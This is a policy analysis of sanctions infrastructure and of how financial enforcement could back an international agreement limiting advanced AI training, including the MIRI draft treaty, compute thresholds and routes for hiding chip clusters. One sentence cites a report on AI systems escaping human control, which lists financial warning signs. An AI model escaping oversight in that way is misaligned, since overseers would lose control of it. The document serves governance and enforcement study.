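CIPS has grown quickly. At its launch it had 19 direct participants and 176 indirect ones, which connect through a direct participant. By the end of 2025 it had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants, according to China Daily. It processed 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 42.6% more than the year before, according to figures cited by the Beijing Municipal Government (2026). Growth has since been slower and less steady. The daily average reached a record 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) in March 2026, up 20% from a year earlier, but had fallen to 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) by May, according to FXC Intelligence (2026).

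Even in its record month, CIPS moved only about 7% as much as CHIPS, which handles around $1.8 trillion a day. Many of CIPS's indirect participants still send their instructions over SWIFT, which has to obey EU sanctions. China is also building another route. A new platform for the digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency, gives member banks direct links to foreign institutions at any hour, according to South China Morning Post's *China accelerates digital yuan push*.

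These systems help China resist sanctions more than impose them. They let Chinese companies trade with Iran or Russia out of OFAC's sight, but the United States can still threaten any participating bank that has dollar business. China could expel a foreign bank from CIPS, but that would frighten only banks with many customers who trade in yuan, though there are more of these banks each year. To threaten the rest, China would have to persuade companies in third countries to pay one another in yuan, and it would probably have to loosen its capital controls first.

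### What other governments can copy

Other countries adopt American rules easily. Since 2022 Britain has adopted strict civil liability and a settlement scheme, and it may adopt the American ownership threshold. *The OFAC/OFSI Comparative Overview* (Best, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-page comparison of the American and British systems that OFAC and OFSI published in June 2026 to help companies comply with both. China's rare-earth rule also borrows American legal ideas, which shows that a rival can do so as readily as an ally.

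Staff take longer to build up, but they are not very expensive. OFSI nearly quadrupled its staff in four years. Governments find it harder to agree to give one office the power to act. The EU could easily afford its own OFAC but has not managed to agree on one.

A government cannot make its currency internationally important by passing a law. In April 2025 the euro was on one side of 29% of foreign-exchange trades, the pound 10% and the yuan 9%, compared with 89% for the dollar (each trade involves two currencies, so the shares add up to 200%). Of the three, only the euro comes close to giving its issuer a threat that banks everywhere must take seriously. The EU has used that threat mostly against small banks, which can often continue doing business in roubles or yuan.

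The pound and the euro still add a good deal to American sanctions. Most of the Russian reserves frozen in 2022 were in Europe, and the United States could not have frozen them by itself.

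## What enforcing an AI agreement through finance would require

Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit advanced AI, and some include sanctions as a penalty. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its staff think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large AI training runs.

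The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored building. The H100 is an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

### What the MIRI draft says about violations

A government that suspects another of cheating would go through these steps:

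1. It notifies the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy it, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for help, including an inspection. The suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, "call for sanctions", or recommend "protective actions".

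Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, governments are supposed to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still lists sanctions and asset restrictions ahead of force.

The draft doesn't specify who would choose the people and companies to sanction, or which banks would have to act. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The treaty's technical body has seven divisions, for subjects such as chip tracking and research controls, but none for sanctions. The draft specifies when a military strike must stop, but not when sanctions must end. In an online version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty,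 with Annotations*, the drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law".

### Other proposals, and the case for little enforcement

Most other proposals contain even less about sanctions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves enforcement out of its scope. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators seize illicit chips and fine data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an agreement in which chips report on their own use and governments punish violators "through other channels", most likely by no longer complying themselves.

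*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only two include financial intelligence. Those two are studies of verification, not complete agreements. The paper doesn't cover who would run the system or respond to a violation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that would make trade restrictions the main penalty. An organisation would certify countries' AI rules, and to earn a certificate, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with countries that lacked one. Governments would not need a new vote to punish each outsider. Banks might also react to the lack of a certificate as they have to money-laundering blacklists, but this is a guess.

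*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a treaty might need hardly any enforcement, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that no informed government would want one. In its example, each of two governments gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

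The argument depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because even the winner could face war, lose control of its system or see a few people seize power at home. But if a government valued winning alone at 15, racing would be its better choice whatever its rival did, and the treaty would need penalties. The argument also covers only governments, and a company that hides a project from its own government may think mainly about the profit.

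### Establishing that someone has cheated

A sanctions system needs at least eight capacities, and four of them must be in place before it can list anyone. None of the proposals covers these capacities in detail, so the judgements below about what a treaty body could borrow are inferences from the record of OFAC and its counterparts.

**Legal power.** A president could probably declare an emergency under IEEPA over foreign AI projects that break the agreement, and OFAC could then list the people behind them. The order would not reach an American company training a model at home with its own money, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest. It might also fail, as the Tornado Cash listing did, against a model that anyone can download and nobody owns. A treaty body has no power over banks, so each member country would have to pass a law in advance requiring its banks to act on the body's findings,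 as Congress did for Security Council sanctions in 1945.

Enforcing an AI agreement through finance would require a body that finds violations. The US government now decides for itself whether it has "reason to believe" an accusation. China would be very unlikely to accept that under a treaty, so the members would have to build their own body. It would need chip specialists and a right of entry, which the MIRI draft provides, as well as a standard of proof for sanctions, which is missing from the draft.

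Evidence of a violation will often be unclear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests responding in steps, from requests for clarification through closer inspection and a temporary shutdown of the chips to partial penalties. Inspectors also may not know whether a company acted alone or for its government. The paper therefore suggests requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations, since they should notice them before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report a large data centre on its territory would then find it harder to claim it did not know.

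To trace payments that violate an AI agreement, the Treasury could use banks' reports and subpoenas as it does now, but it may search SWIFT messages only in terrorism cases. The United States would need a new agreement with the EU to use SWIFT data from Europe against AI violators. A treaty body could hardly build its own payments database, because the European Parliament objected strongly to sending such data even to the United States, an ally. The body could instead send names to each country's financial intelligence unit and ask for matches, as FinCEN does with American banks, but it would have to trust each government to answer honestly about its own companies.

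Banks would also need to know what to report. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chipmakers and compare those payments with customs records. They expect cheats to use shell companies. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) notes that transaction data alone can't definitively identify a financial crime. That is especially true here, because a payment for chips looks the same whether they are in a monitored building or a hidden one.

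OFAC's investigators are experts in finance, not computing. A treaty body could hire a small team with both kinds of expertise at a modest cost, about that of a UN panel of experts.

The technical body would have more trouble getting secret intelligence. The MIRI draft relies on governments to volunteer what their spies learn, and it requires the body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. An American agency with a source inside a Chinese laboratory would therefore have good reason to withhold what it learned from that source.

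### Making the penalty work, and ending it

**A list with an ownership rule.** This is the easiest part to copy. A treaty body could adopt the 50 percent rule and publish names in OFAC's format, so that banks could load them into their existing software. It would have to decide whether to add listed owners' stakes together and whether control counts as well as ownership, since the United States, the EU and Britain differ. It could also list individual chips by serial number, much as OFAC lists individual tankers.

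Enforcing an AI agreement through finance would require foreign banks to comply. They comply with US sanctions because they need their accounts in New York, and no treaty body can make banks depend on it in that way. A treaty body would have to rely on the leverage of the United States and, to a lesser extent, of countries that use the euro or the pound.

Banks might also refuse more business than the rules require. The draft's limit is 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, an amount a university or hospital might spend. If a bank had to check every such buyer and risked a fine for missing one, it might refuse small chip dealers altogether. Clear instructions would help, as would punishing banks only for carelessness.

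OFAC has procedures for granting licences and hearing appeals. An AI sanctions list would need licences ready on the first day, because hospitals or payment firms might depend on a listed company's software. The Treasury learned this when it sanctioned the aluminium producer Rusal. National authorities could issue the licences from a common text.

The treaty body would have to create a procedure for companies and individuals to appeal being put on the sanctions list, because the MIRI draft only lets governments dispute each other's actions. Without one, European judges would probably soon refuse to enforce the list, as they did in the *Kadi* cases. The closest model would be an independent reviewer like the UN's ombudsperson, with access to the technical evidence.

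Rusal is again the best American example of clear terms for release from sanctions, because its owner knew exactly what he had to do. An AI listing could be just as specific and require the violator to hand over its chips, admit inspectors and account for every copy of the forbidden model. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a copy fits on a few disks.

Diplomats have little practice writing such terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. The MIRI draft requires protective actions to stop once the violator has surrendered or destroyed its chips, and the same rule could apply to sanctions.

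### Paying for 5,000 hidden chips

Suppose someone secretly assembles 5,000 H100s, Scher and Thiergart's example of a small-to-medium cluster that could join others in a large training run. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the cluster's chips would cost about $156 million, close to the value of the chips in the Hao Global smuggling case.

Satellites would probably miss the building, because a cluster this size draws only about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program trained to spot data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. Financial information could therefore matter more here than for a giant data centre.

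How much a bank sees depends on where the chips come from. The ratings in the last column are inferences.

| How the cheat gets the chips | What banks could see | Chance that payments reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Buys Nvidia chips from foreign dealers in dollars | Large payments from new companies with no history in computing | Fair |
| Splits the purchase into 313 orders of up to 16 chips | Payments of about $500,000 from many buyers | Low, unless someone connects the buyers |
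| Pays dealers in cryptocurrency | Little, until a dealer exchanges the coins for ordinary money | Fair if the exchange cooperates |
| Rents the chips from a cloud company | Monthly bills that look like any other customer's | Low, though the cloud company could notice |
| Buys Chinese-made chips in China with yuan | Nothing outside China | Very low |
| Is a ministry or army spending its own budget | A transfer inside one government | Very low |
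| Moves chips out of a data centre it already owns | No payment | None |

The last route is a serious weakness because so many chips are already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, and the hidden cluster would need half a percent of those.

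Cloud rental deserves more attention than it gets. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about AI systems that escape human control, lists odd bills, chip purchases and cryptocurrency flows as warning signs. The same records could expose people who violate an AI agreement, but the cloud company would have a clearer view of those records than its bank would.

The forbidden training run costs little. At an assumed electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, powering the whole cluster for five days would cost less than $50,000. Bankers and investigators are unlikely to notice the run, so they have to detect the purchase of the cluster.

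### Days to train, months to build a case

At their theoretical top speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days. Real training is slower, and Scher and colleagues assume half that speed in their cost estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten collected other proposals with higher limits, including those by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

| Training banned above | Proposal | Time for 5,000 H100s at half speed |
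|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 4.7 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 47 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Nearly 13 years |

Under the MIRI draft, a cheat has five days to answer the first complaint and could finish the run in that time. An American bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, long enough for six such runs, and Europol waits an average of 50 days for financial data, long enough for ten. Even once they have the evidence, officials may hesitate, as Commerce did for months over Megaspeed.

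A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce superintelligence, though. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. Anyone trying to build something far more powerful would probably need many larger runs, which would give investigators more time. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, about 560 chips could do the work of the original 5,000, and they would cost about $17 million instead of $156 million. This is one reason their draft also bans research into more efficient training.

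Financial enforcement therefore works best before training starts, while the violator is buying chips and fitting out a building. Finke cites four months as the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, and a 5-megawatt site might take less. During that time, a bank's report could lead to an inspection or a frozen payment. Sanctions imposed after the run could not undo the training, though they could still punish the people involved, discourage imitators and make the model hard to sell.

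### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest design leaves everything to the Treasury, which would list violators on its own evidence. This design could start soonest, because the Treasury already has the staff and the sanctions list, and banks already fear violating its sanctions. But other governments would suspect the United States of using the treaty against commercial rivals, especially if the Treasury kept its evidence secret.

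In a second design, several governments agree on common grounds for listing and act together, as the United States and its allies did when they froze Russia's reserves in 2022. This would close off euros and pounds as well as dollars, and each country would keep its own courts. However, each government could delay or drop a name to protect its own companies.

In the third design, an international secretariat would establish the facts and publish its evidence, and member governments would have promised in advance to list the violator within, say, ten days. This design is the most promising of the three because it combines trusted technical findings with banks that already obey national authorities, but it would also take the longest to create.

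The outcome depends heavily on who cheats. These entries, too, are inferences.

| Violator | US listing alone | Coordinated national lists | Secretariat finds, governments list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a smaller country | Strong if it needs dollars | Stronger, with fewer currencies left to use | Strongest, if its own government has promised to act |
| Private Chinese company | Cuts off foreign investors and suppliers, but China may forbid its banks to comply | Adds pressure from European customers and banks | China might shut the project down itself |
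| Chinese state project | Weak | Expensive for everyone, and unlikely to stop it | China could block the finding under the MIRI draft's rules |
| Private American company | OFAC mostly can't act; a US criminal law could | Allies could freeze its foreign assets | Washington would have promised to act against it |
| US government project | None | Allies would hesitate, because their banks need dollars | Washington could block the finding |

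Members could remove the veto from the third design by letting a finding stand unless the whole Council agreed to reject it, much as the UN ombudsperson's recommendations do. They would also have to protect the secretariat's staffing, or it could end up as empty as the UN's restored Iran panel. Under the MIRI draft, the Council appoints the technical body's director by consensus, and only Council members fund the body. Either country could therefore leave the post vacant or withhold its money. Both would be harder if all members had to make fixed contributions and an acting director took over automatically.

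### If the United States or China cheats

Even a well-protected finding would not stop a determined superpower. China could pay for a state project in yuan, use chips made at home, and order its banks to ignore foreign sanctions lists. Other governments could respond with a measure as large as the freeze on Russia's reserves, but that freeze didn't end the war in Ukraine, and China has a much bigger economy and more ways to retaliate.

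The United States would be even harder to punish through finance. Foreign governments can't cut it off from its own currency, and European banks that tried to enforce sanctions against an American project could lose their accounts in New York. China could restrict rare earth exports again, but that would be a trade sanction and would not stop a cluster that was already running.

Finke similarly expects that, unless the signatories can switch off each other's chips, great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The strongest penalty for them is probably that the other side would stop complying too, as Aarne and Petrie describe. That threat works only if both governments fear a race as much as Katzke and Futerman think they should.

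Hardware might eventually enforce an agreement in ways that finance can't. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. A switch would act faster than any bank and work regardless of the currency used to buy the chips. But each government would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis. Scher and Thiergart also expect most such verification technology to need years of development. Switches wouldn't affect undeclared chips, so investigators would still need to find out who was buying them.
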